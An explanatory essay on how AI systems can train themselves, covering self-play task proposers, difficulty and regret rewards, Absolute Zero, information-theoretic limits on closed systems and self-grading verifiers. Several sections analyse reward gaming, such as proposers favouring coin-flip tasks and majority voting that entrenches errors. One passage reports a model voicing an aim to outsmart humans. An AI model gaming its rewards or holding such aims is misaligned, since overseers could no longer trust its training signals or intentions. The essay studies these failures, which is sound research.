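Alice therefore gets the most reward from a task that Alice can do quickly and Bob can't do at all. A long task that Bob fails earns Alice less reward than a short one, so the best choice is the simplest task Bob can't do. Once Bob learns it, the reward disappears and Alice has to find another task.

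In one experiment, the world was a small maze with a light switch, a door and a switch that opened the door. Alice touched nothing at first, then began to use one object, and later set tasks that involved two or three. A version of Alice that moved at random never used more than one. Bob's real task was to turn on the light, open the door and reach a flag. With these games as extra practice, Bob needed far fewer attempts at the real task than a learner that practised only the real task. The comparison doesn't count the games with Alice, so it doesn't show that the total amount of practice fell.

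The benefit also depended on how closely the games resembled the real task, which always began in the dark. When most games began with the light on, undoing worked well, because Alice would switch the light off and Bob had to switch it on again. Repeating worked poorly, because Bob rarely started in the dark. Bob was getting better at Alice's tasks in both cases, so this is a small example of premise 5.

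Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that applies to a world with a finite number of states and no randomness. If neither Alice nor Bob can gain by changing only their own policy, Bob must know the quickest route between any two states, because otherwise Alice could earn a reward by demonstrating a route on which Bob was too slow. Alice's reward is then always zero, and Bob has nothing left to learn.

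In practice, the learning can get stuck much earlier. Alice gets the most reward by repeating her highest-reward task, so nothing encourages variety. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices and discouraging them from behaving alike.

### Rewarding a proposer for difficulty

A proposer that writes a task down instead of acting it out has no completion time to compare with the solver's. Its reward can instead depend on the solver's success rate p, which the training program estimates from several attempts. Three possible formulas are p(1 − p), 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, and 1 − p, except that this last reward is set to zero when p is 0 or 1.

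| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | Tasks it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | Medium difficulty |
| 1 − 2 × (distance of p from 1/2) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Medium difficulty, more strictly |
| 1 − p, with zero at both ends | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | Hard but not hopeless |

The two formulas that peak at a solve rate of 0.5 differ mainly in how fast they fall away from it. At a solve rate of 0.1, p(1 − p) still pays 36% of its maximum, while 1 − 2|p − 1/2| pays 20%. (R-Zero, a system in which a language model also judges its own answers, uses a version of the stricter formula.)

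Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 − p for a language model that sets itself programming puzzles. Read literally, this formula pays most for a puzzle that the solver almost never solves. But the system estimates the solve rate from only eight attempts, and an extremely hard puzzle usually produces eight failures and a reward of zero. On average, the proposer therefore earns

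(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is 0.07 at a solve rate of 0.01, 0.47 at 0.1, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.10 at 0.9. It peaks at 0.65 when the solve rate is about 0.26, so the best puzzle is one the solver gets right about one time in four.

A preference for hard tasks is useful because the solver can practise them for longer before mastering them, but it can also earn the proposer a good reward for a puzzle whose stored answer is wrong. If the solver occasionally produces the same wrong answer by accident, the puzzle looks hard but solvable.

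### Regret

*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the score the learner gets, so unlike a solve rate, it shows whether the learner could do better. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used regret to train a program that builds mazes.

If a maze has no route to the goal, the best achievable score and the learner's score are both zero, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero if the learner already solves the maze as well as possible. A maze builder rewarded for regret therefore gains nothing from impossible mazes, whereas one rewarded for the learner's failures can get the maximum reward every time by walling off the goal.

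The trouble is that finding the best achievable score requires a perfect solver, and anyone who had one wouldn't need to train another. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, replaces the perfect solver with a second learner, the *antagonist*, which trains alongside the main learner, the *protagonist*. Both attempt each maze several times, and the estimate is

regret ≈ antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

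The maze builder and the antagonist get more reward when regret is high, and the protagonist gets more when it is low. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, a short maze that only the antagonist can solve produces more regret than a long one. Like Alice, the maze builder then gets the most reward for setting the easiest task that the learner cannot yet solve.

PAIRED's mazes became more complex during training, and its protagonists did better on difficult mazes designed by people than learners trained by two other methods. They solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another large maze in 18%. Learners trained with a maze builder that was rewarded for their failures solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained on random mazes solved neither.

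Dennis and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's largest regret on any maze is as small as possible, but they acknowledge that learners trained together may never reach one. The estimate of regret can also be wrong during training. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both learners, both score zero and the builder gets no reward for proposing it. The antagonist may also be better than the protagonist at something trivial. Jiang found that PAIRED often generated simple tracks for a simulated racing car that happened to suit the antagonist.

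Other methods estimate regret from a single learner's experience. *No Regrets* tested two such estimates on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles, and neither reliably identified the layouts that the robot could solve only some of the time. Learners trained with them spent much of their practice on layouts they had already mastered. The problem was with the estimates, since exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it.

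The paper instead proposes going back to the solve rate, p. By default, the learner tries 5,000 random layouts, and the training program keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 rounds, half of the practice uses these layouts. This method did better than the regret-based methods on four sets of tasks. The extra attempts take little computing time in a fast simulator, but they would take a lot for a language model that writes several pages of reasoning per attempt.

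### The coin-flip problem

If a proposer asks the solver to guess a coin flip, the solve rate stays at 0.5 because there is nothing to learn. Yet p(1 − p) and 1 − 2|p − 1/2| both give this task the highest possible reward. The version of 1 − p with eight attempts gives it 0.50 on average, not far below its maximum of 0.65.

As *No Regrets* notes, p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either a success or a failure, so it measures how inconsistent the solver is. A solver may be inconsistent because it has half learned a skill, or because the result depends on luck. The earlier calculation, in which p(1 − p) was the learning signal, applies only if the learner can raise its solve rate by changing its policy. If the task is to guess a coin flip, no change of policy raises the solve rate. Eight guesses will still nearly always include some right and some wrong, so training keeps adjusting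 the policy in random directions.

This problem gets worse with more training. As the solver masters an ordinary puzzle, the proposer's reward for it falls to zero, but the reward for coin flips never falls. A proposer that trains for long enough could therefore end up producing little else.

Selecting tasks by exact regret would rule out the coin flip, since nobody can do better than 0.5 on average, but selecting them by PAIRED's estimate would not. Suppose each learner makes four guesses, each about a new flip. The antagonist's best score is 1 unless all four guesses are wrong, so it averages 0.94, while the protagonist's average score is 0.5. The estimated regret is 0.44, however long the two learners practise.

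Real tasks can resemble coin flips even when nothing about them is random. A question may have two reasonable answers when the checker accepts only one. A program may scramble a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even. With enough time, the solver could work through every step of the scrambling, but it may not get better at this with a realistic amount of practice. So a task that one solver can't learn may be learnable for another, and the solve rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

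### Measuring learning progress

A more direct approach is to reward the proposer for the solver's improvement:

learning progress = solve rate after practice − solve rate before practice

On average, this is zero for a coin flip, a task the solver has already mastered, or a task it cannot learn. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar ideal reward for a proposer, the expected improvement from training on the task, but their system uses 1 − p as a substitute.

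The main problem with measuring progress is that it takes many attempts. Suppose practice raises a solve rate from 0.50 to 0.55. With eight attempts before and eight after, chance alone typically changes the measured difference by about 0.25, which is five times the real improvement. Reducing this to 0.025 takes about 800 attempts before and 800 after. With fewer attempts, a proposer that selects tasks for the greatest measured progress will often pick one with a random outcome, such as guessing a coin flip, because the solver's score happened to rise by chance.

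It is also hard to tell which task caused an improvement, because each update to a model usually combines the results of many tasks. Measuring one task's effect properly would require a separate round of training on that task alone, followed by a test on similar tasks, since the solver may have memorised the answer to the original.

A method that takes less computation is to sort tasks into kinds and track the average solve rate for each. The rate for algebra problems might rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over a week of training while the rate for predicting coin flips stayed at 0.5. But this requires a sensible way to sort the tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that an earlier system needed a range of goals that it could explicitly divide into parts. They avoided this need by having Alice, the agent that sets tasks, act out the goals. The method also measures only past progress, so a kind of task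 on which the solver is about to improve can look the same as one on which it can't improve, such as predicting coin flips.

Designers can instead keep a difficulty reward that is easy to compute and exclude coin flips by filtering out unsuitable tasks or, as Bailey and colleagues do, by adding a reward for task quality.

### Absolute Zero

In Zhao and colleagues' system, a single language model writes and solves puzzles about Python programs. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. For example, a program might add up the odd numbers in a list, so that the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 4. The model practises three types of task:

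- *Deduction*: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The list 1, 3 would be as good an answer as 1, 2, 3.
- *Induction*: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The solver sees only half of the examples, and its program has to work on the others too.

The verifier is a code executor, software that runs programs. For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and the executor runs the program to get the output. The model can therefore set a puzzle it can't yet solve and still store the correct answer. This is a big advantage over a proposer that has to supply its own answers.

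The executor also helps exclude programs with random outputs by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that flips a fair coin would pass this check half the time, but the system also bans Python's modules for random numbers, clocks and hashing (a standard way of scrambling data). The proposer could still write a program that scrambles data using ordinary arithmetic.

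Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, none of which the models had trained on. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics averages:

| Starting model | Score before training | After Absolute Zero | Best rival from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 (22,000 programming problems) |
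| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 (57,000 problems, mainly mathematics) |

Absolute Zero's results show that self-made puzzles can be about as useful as a large collection of selected problems, but not that they are better. The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model of this size by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6, but those two models started from different versions of Qwen. When both started from the ordinary version, the model trained on 57,000 selected problems was ahead by 1.8 points.

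The improvement in mathematics is good evidence for premise 5. After the models trained only on Python puzzles, the Coder model's average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and the ordinary model's rose from 27.5 to 38.4. Rival models trained on human-selected programming problems gained 0.65 points on average. But each model gave only one answer per question, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at using abilities they already had.

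The evidence for premise 3 is weaker. In one version, Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles and asked it to write them without rewarding it for choosing the right difficulty. The ordinary Qwen model reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, so training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Using only deduction puzzles lowered the score by 3.5 points, and no longer showing the proposer earlier puzzles lowered it by 3, so variety seems to have mattered more than precise difficulty.

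These models trained for only 500 steps, so a longer run might give a different result. The untrained proposer also used the same network as the solver, so it changed as the solver trained, whereas Bailey and colleagues' proposer was frozen.

"Zero data" means that people supplied no problems or solutions for this stage of training. The model had already learned to write programs from a vast amount of human text and code. The approach depends on that earlier training, although *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes it as starting from "nothing but a base model". A language model with random parameters would get nowhere, like a theorem prover that tries random strings, because it would almost never write a program that runs.

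The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2. People also chose the three types of puzzle, wrote the instructions and checks, and supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems like theirs, which learn without human-written tasks, still need oversight. The Llama version of their system sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, such as an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

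### When the space of tasks is fixed

A proposer can only choose tasks it can express. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D playground in which each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and the other players' policies. The goals use a few relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, and their opposites. These relations apply to players, floors, and objects with four possible shapes and three possible colours. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow pyramid.

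A small vocabulary like this can produce a very large number of tasks. For example, there are 161,700 ways to choose three conditions from a set of 100, even without changing the landscape or the other players. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each learner in the final generation practised on 3.4 million different tasks, which covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

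The training program chose tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy, and kept changing them as the learners improved. Stooke and colleagues report that training on an unchanging mix of tasks did not succeed, which supports premise 3. The final learners earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that had not appeared in training.

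No XLand goal involves algebra or conversation, so a learner could practise there indefinitely without improving at either. The number of tasks is also a poor guide to how much a learner can gain from them, because one that can find and carry any object and recognise each relation has much of what it needs for millions of goals. Most of the remaining difficulty has to come from the landscapes and the other players. DeepMind describes the learning as potentially open-ended, "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space" and the learner's network, but that is a large limitation. The virtual assistant that Jiang and colleagues imagined, which practised on simulated web pages, would have the same limitation.

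Python allows a far wider range of tasks than XLand, because a program can express any computation. Absolute Zero is therefore unlikely to run out of puzzles. But its puzzles are only about programs, inputs and outputs, so the model never practises finding out what a customer wants a program to do. To get beyond its three types of puzzle, the proposer would have to invent new kinds of goal and reliable ways to check them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to define for itself how a proposal becomes a checkable problem, but leave this to future research.

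## Whether a closed system can learn anything new

Absolute Zero writes its own puzzles and learns from its own answers. One objection to such training is that a model can't learn anything from its own output that it didn't put there. This objection can be stated exactly in information theory, and it applies most directly to a *closed system*, a training process that receives no outside information after it starts.

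### What a model's own samples can tell it

*Mutual information*, written I(W; X), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose a fair coin has landed in another room, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. There is one bit of uncertainty before the report and about 0.47 bits after it, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

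Now suppose a model learns from this report and writes a million sentences about the coin. The *data-processing inequality* applies whenever Y is made from X alone, perhaps with some added randomness:

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

The million sentences together therefore carry at most 0.53 bits about the coin, and training on them can't give the model more information about it. Copying errors reduce the information. If a second model repeats the report but gets it wrong 10% of the time, its version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits.

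*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to language models that train on their own output. Let P(t) be the model's parameters in round t, and W the ability it is trying to acquire. The model writes new training data, and the next version comes from the old parameters and these data. The data contain nothing about W that the old parameters lacked, so

I(W; P(t+1)) ≤ I(W; P(t))

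This holds for any training algorithm, as long as nothing enters from outside the loop. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) says that in practice the information usually shrinks, because each round uses a limited number of samples and introduces errors. The paper describes a judge model that trained repeatedly on its own verdicts and became stricter every round, until it rejected nearly everything.

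*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the sceptical case that a system does not improve just by learning to match its own output. It also needs to test proposed changes against a standard other than its current output. This doesn't require humans to be present, but the system must keep "channels through which its own current model can be proved wrong".

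The inequality is a theorem, but it limits what a model knows about W, which is different from how well the model performs. The chess networks that always played their first choice received no new information, yet they beat the players they had copied. A model can similarly become more reliable by training on its own most common answers.

### Consequences that take work to find

Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could work out. Such a person could find the best move in any chess position from the rules alone, so by this measure a chess program that knows the rules has nothing to learn.

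Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this fits AlphaZero badly. A short program can hold both the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, yet training fills megabytes of parameters with knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

Another standard measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, has the same problem. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. AlphaZero's random numbers can come from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed procedure that stretches a short seed into a long string of random-looking digits. A short program can then produce the trained network, so the network's complexity is tiny. By this measure, instructions for training AlphaZero contain about as much information as AlphaZero itself, although the instructions produce a good player only after a long training run.

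Arithmetic has a smaller example. The number 8,633 completely determines its two prime factors, but most people need several minutes to find them and only seconds to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore proposed counting only the information that a limited predictor can use. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to an army that can't decrypt them. Decryption makes the information usable without adding anything from outside. The paper describes this as invalidating the data-processing inequality, though the inequality fails only for usable information and still holds for mutual information.

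Finzi and colleagues go further by separating structure that a learner can extract from randomness that it can't. For a given set of data X, they consider every program P that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the second term for that program is the randomness that remains for a learner with this much time. A long series of coin flips has very low epiplexity because a very short program predicts it as well as any other, and nearly all of its bits are randomness.

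Researchers can estimate epiplexity roughly by training a network and adding up how far its loss on each new example exceeds the final loss. If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and the final loss is 2, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on *cellular automata*. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, which produces patterns that look random, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces complicated but partly understandable patterns, they kept improving as they used more compute.

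These three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. So computation can turn simple rules into material worth learning or into noise, as in puzzles that only scramble a number.

The mathematical proofs cover less than the experiments. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, a fixed program can turn a short random seed into a much longer string that no learner with realistic computing time can distinguish from random digits. For such a learner, the string contains far more information than the seed, but all the added information is randomness. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is very slow. The case that self-play creates useful structure therefore depends mainly on examples such as AlphaZero and rule 54.

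Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular purpose, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. A network could learn a lot about rule 54 and be no better at algebra, so premise 5 still needs its own evidence.

The form of a task affects how much a learner gets from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from Lichess, putting the final position either after the moves or before them. Both orders contain the same information for a learner with unlimited computing power. But the trained models, given enough compute, learned more structure when they saw the final position first, probably because working out how a position arose requires a better understanding of the board. This may be a reason to include problems that require working backwards, such as Absolute Zero's task of finding an input that produces a given output.

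### How much a verifier adds

A closed system can contain a verifier, provided the verifier was there from the start. Each check then moves some information from the verifier into the model. A pass-or-fail check has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the average for a task with solve rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Solve rate | Bits per check | Checks needed for 1,000 bits, at least |
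|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.81 | 1,200 |
| 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.54 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 12,400 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.011 | 87,700 |

At a solve rate of 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits of information but occurs on average only once in a hundred checks. Each failure provides just 0.014 bits, because failure is so likely.

Demonstrations carry much more information. If a model predicts a 500-word worked solution with an average loss of two bits per word, the solution carries 1,000 bits. Many of those bits concern the wording rather than the mathematics, but the comparison helps explain why copying people is an efficient way to begin training.

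A few bits can still make a large difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers researchers who finish several training runs and use the correct answers to choose the best one. Choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3, yet a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one strategy from a million, if each answer rules out half of those that remain. The number of bits per check therefore limits how fast a learner can take in information, but is a poor guide to how good it can become.

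The kind of information a learner gains depends on the verifier. Lean's compiler checks whether a proof follows from rules already in the system. Someone who knew those rules and had unlimited computing power could predict every verdict, so the checks help a learner with limited computing power find consequences of what the system already contains. A laboratory test of a new alloy's strength is different because the result may depend on facts that nobody put into the system.

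For this reason, a closed system that includes a verifier from the start is still subject to the data-processing inequality. The model can gain information from the verifier, but the two together can't gain any about the outside world.

### A model that learned that the Earth is flat

Suppose a language model learns only from the writings of people who all believe the Earth is flat. If they would have written the same texts whether the Earth was flat or round, the texts contain no information about its shape, and neither does anything the model derives from them. Debating copies of itself could just make the model better at defending the mistake, and any simulator it wrote to test its beliefs would also have a flat Earth.

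Real texts would probably contain some clues. Sailors might have recorded that the hull of a departing ship disappears before its mast, and astronomers that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round. A model reasoning from these records might conclude that the Earth is round, even if none of the people who wrote them had. The conclusion would be new, but the information behind it would have come from the sailors and astronomers. If the records contain no clue, only a new observation can correct the belief.

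Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about present-day models. They write that without grounding in real-world data, a system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is. They suggest that a system should learn a model of how its actions affect the world and use it to plan. It should also keep correcting this model against what happens in the world, which a closed system can't do.

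Einstein's general theory of relativity is a harder case, because he corrected Newton's theory mostly by thinking. Zahavy (2026) uses it in *LLMs can't jump* to argue that language models lack an ability that scientific invention requires. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that observations had confirmed Newton's theory with extreme precision. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns from prediction errors would therefore have had almost nothing to learn from, and Zahavy thinks it would also have explained the shift by assuming an extra planet.

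Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but calls the model "structurally incapable" of finding them. One historical example can't establish that, because there may be ways to reach those assumptions other than the one Einstein took.

The example also shows how much thinking can achieve with old observations. Einstein arrived at his theory before anyone had measured how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. But Eddington's measurement some years later is part of the reason to believe that theory rather than another elegant one. A closed system might invent the right theory in the same way, but it could not run the test.

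The sociologist of science Harry Collins makes nearly the same distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He says that a computer working with fixed rules or clean data can make discoveries, including some that people lack the speed or endurance to make, but that science also involves collecting data and deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s, people claimed that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but they had given it data that already fitted the laws.

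It therefore makes sense to separate *deductive* questions, which known rules settle, from *empirical* questions, which depend on how the world happens to be:

| Question | What settles it | Can a closed system settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can White force a win from this chess position? | The rules of chess | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Does this theorem follow from these axioms? | A proof checker | Yes, if it can find a proof or a disproof |
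| Does this program sort the list correctly? | Running the program | Yes |
| Is this program what the customer wanted? | The customer | Only if its starting data contain the answer |
| Is this new drug safe? | Trials on patients | Only if its starting data contain the answer |

The division isn't perfectly sharp. Much of chemistry follows from known laws of physics, so a large enough computer could in principle replace many experiments. But the calculation often takes so long that an experiment is faster. A simulation of a particular patient or river would also need measurements to start from.

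### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024) is much more optimistic about closed systems in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He imagines a learner inside such a system and an observer outside who judges its performance but can't pass the judgment back in. He claims the learner can master any ability the observer wants, as long as it has good feedback, broad coverage, and enough capacity and resources.

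The feedback must be informative, meaning not too rare, noisy or late, and aligned, meaning that it rewards what the observer wants throughout training. Because the observer can't intervene, the feedback has to come from a substitute, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul notes that a learner can use feedback to correct its behaviour but has no way to correct the feedback itself.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant situations that appear in the learner's experience. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because the learner gets feedback only on what it tries. KataGo, for example, rarely practised with large rings of stones.

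Schaul expects limits on capacity and resources to be temporary, because computing power keeps growing and reinforcement learning has often succeeded once researchers scaled it up. This is the weakest part of the argument. Schaul makes a good case that all three conditions are necessary, but the claim that they are also sufficient rests largely on those past successes.

His main example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The observer only wants to know whether the system has found a proof. If that were also the reward, the learner would fail every time and learn nothing. So the system contains a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a reward of 1 for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It also has a list of lemmas, or intermediate results, which starts empty.

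The learner writes proofs, checks them, and adds its own statements to the list. Over time it may learn to break theorems into simpler parts and find reusable lemmas. It then proves more of the statements on the list, until it reaches the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system.

The data-processing inequality is no obstacle here, because the axioms already determine what can be proved. But the example doesn't show that the learner will reach the goal. The lemmas that are easiest to find and reuse may lead to other parts of mathematics. The learner might also earn unlimited reward by writing slightly different proofs of one easy theorem, depending on what the system counts as a new proof. Lean guarantees that every proof is correct, but the designers still have to make sure the rewarded proofs lead towards the goal.

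In a footnote, Schaul admits that the example avoids most of the feedback problem, because mathematics has a reliable checker and most uses of language don't. He also writes that no current way of training language models gives feedback good enough for this kind of learning. Predicting the next word stays close to real text but doesn't measure what users want. Collecting human preferences does measure this, but the system is then no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences can stay inside the system, but the learner can find answers that that model wrongly rates highly.

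Schaul proposes to solve this by having the learner play many *language games*, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for language in general. Another critic then only has to judge which games are worth playing, and can do so after seeing what the learner gained from them. This requires less judging, but someone still has to build a critic that can tell which games are useful. Schaul leaves open whether measures such as learning progress would be enough when the learner also invents the games.

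He compares the process to a circle of philosophers who talk for thousands of years without collecting any observations. They could develop a great deal of mathematics but could hardly discover which bacteria cause which diseases.

This is consistent with Schaul's claim about mastering any ability, because his feedback condition excludes such cases. A closed system can't contain informative feedback about the cause of a disease unless someone included the relevant observations at the start. His conditions are therefore much harder to meet in medicine than in mathematics, however much computing power is available.

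### Whether endless novelty means endless improvement

Schaul also co-wrote *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which defines learning that never ends. The paper calls a system *open-ended* if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. The products can be anything that comes in a sequence, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go program.

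Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products. The system is novel if, for any product T still to come, there is a later product T′ that is harder to predict:

L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

It is learnable if studying more products always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

A television that shows random noise fails this definition because nothing is new once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed. A television that keeps switching to randomly chosen channels always shows something new, but watching old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

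Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student might find the designs new and instructive, while a mouse couldn't learn from them and an alien that already knew a great deal about aircraft might find nothing new.

By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. They count AdA, a learner that practised in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible tasks, as open-ended only for about a month. After that, its new abilities began to level off because of limits in the tasks and in the size of its network.

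Endless novelty in this sense doesn't guarantee endless improvement, because the definition doesn't measure how good the products are. For example, a program could keep inventing card games, each with more complicated rules than the last and each partly built from earlier ones. Someone who studied the earlier games would predict the later ones better, and there would always be a harder one to come. Yet the games might never become more enjoyable, and the program might never get better at anything else.

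A system could also meet the definition for ever while the amount of novelty shrank towards nothing. For example, the expected errors for successive products might be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each higher than the one before but all below 2.

A system can also keep improving without producing anything novel. If a program's error rate halves every month, for example, its improvement is predictable.

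Hughes and colleagues don't claim that novelty is sufficient. They write that self-play like AlphaGo's can't by itself produce science that combines ideas from different fields. In their view, a system on the way to superhuman intelligence will have to create, refute and refine its own explanations "in interaction with a source of evidence". A proof checker built in at the start could provide much of that evidence in mathematics, but in most sciences the evidence would have to come from new observations, so the system could not stay closed.

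## What happens when the learner judges its own answers

Most questions have no equivalent of a proof checker. A language model that practises history or medicine needs another source of grades, and the easiest one to use is the model itself. Premise 4 requires these grades to be correct, just as Schaul's argument about closed systems required feedback that rewards the right thing.

Yang and colleagues call a system self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, even if it uses a separate verifier or a teacher model. The term therefore covers both a system that uses a compiler to check its answers and one that judges its answers itself.

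### How independent the verifier is

Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. It then rewards 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn more reward on average, so the learner improves, but more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier.

Now suppose a verifier is always correct on 80% of questions, but on the rest it accepts the same mistake the learner tends to make. This verifier is about as accurate overall as the previous one, but it rewards the mistake every time on those questions, so further practice makes the mistake more common. A verifier therefore does the most harm when it makes the same mistakes as the learner.

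The table orders common verifiers from the most independent of the learner to the least:

| Verifier | How a wrong answer can earn a reward |
|---|---|
| Game rules | Hardly ever, because the rules define what winning is |
| Proof checker | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
| Program tests | The program passes the tests but fails on other inputs |
| Source documents | The document is wrong, or the model misread it when writing the question |
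| Another model | Both models make the same mistake, or the answer exploits a weakness of the judge |
| The learner's own majority vote | The learner makes the same mistake consistently |

The order is only approximate, since carelessly written program tests may be worse than a careful second model. *LongZero* (2026) lists systems that check answers by running code or taking a majority vote, and others that reward a model for confidence in its answer. Confidence has the same weakness as a majority vote, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

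The verifiers most independent of the learner cover the fewest subjects. The rules of Go apply only to Go, while a majority vote among the learner's own answers works on any question with a short answer.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgement if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. The prime factors of 8,633, for example, are much harder to find than to check.

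*When Updating Stops Being Learning* credits Song and colleagues (2024) with introducing the *generation-verification gap*, which measures this advantage. In its simplest form, it is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. It then checks its answers and accepts 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are 75% accurate, compared with 50% for all its answers, so the gap is 25 percentage points. If the model trains on the accepted answers until it gives only the kinds of answer it accepts, its accuracy rises to 75%.

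At that point the model accepts everything it writes, although a quarter of it is wrong. The gap is zero, and another round of the same training would teach it nothing. Training has removed the mistakes the model could recognise and left the rest.

In real training, a model may become better at checking answers as it learns. But it may also start out no better at checking answers than at producing them. For example, a model asked where a playwright was born can only check its answer against the same memory that produced it.

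### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest way for a model to grade its own answers is to attempt the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Each attempt then earns a reward if it matches that answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The other 15% of its answers are scattered. With enough attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote. If every round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, this is what happens:

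| Rounds of training | Share of the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% |

The model's average reward equals the wrong answer's share, and it nearly doubles while accuracy falls to a quarter of what it was.

Collecting more votes makes the common mistake more likely to win. With ten votes, the mistake wins about half the time and the right answer a little over a third, and the rest are ties. With a thousand votes, the mistake wins about 96% of the time.

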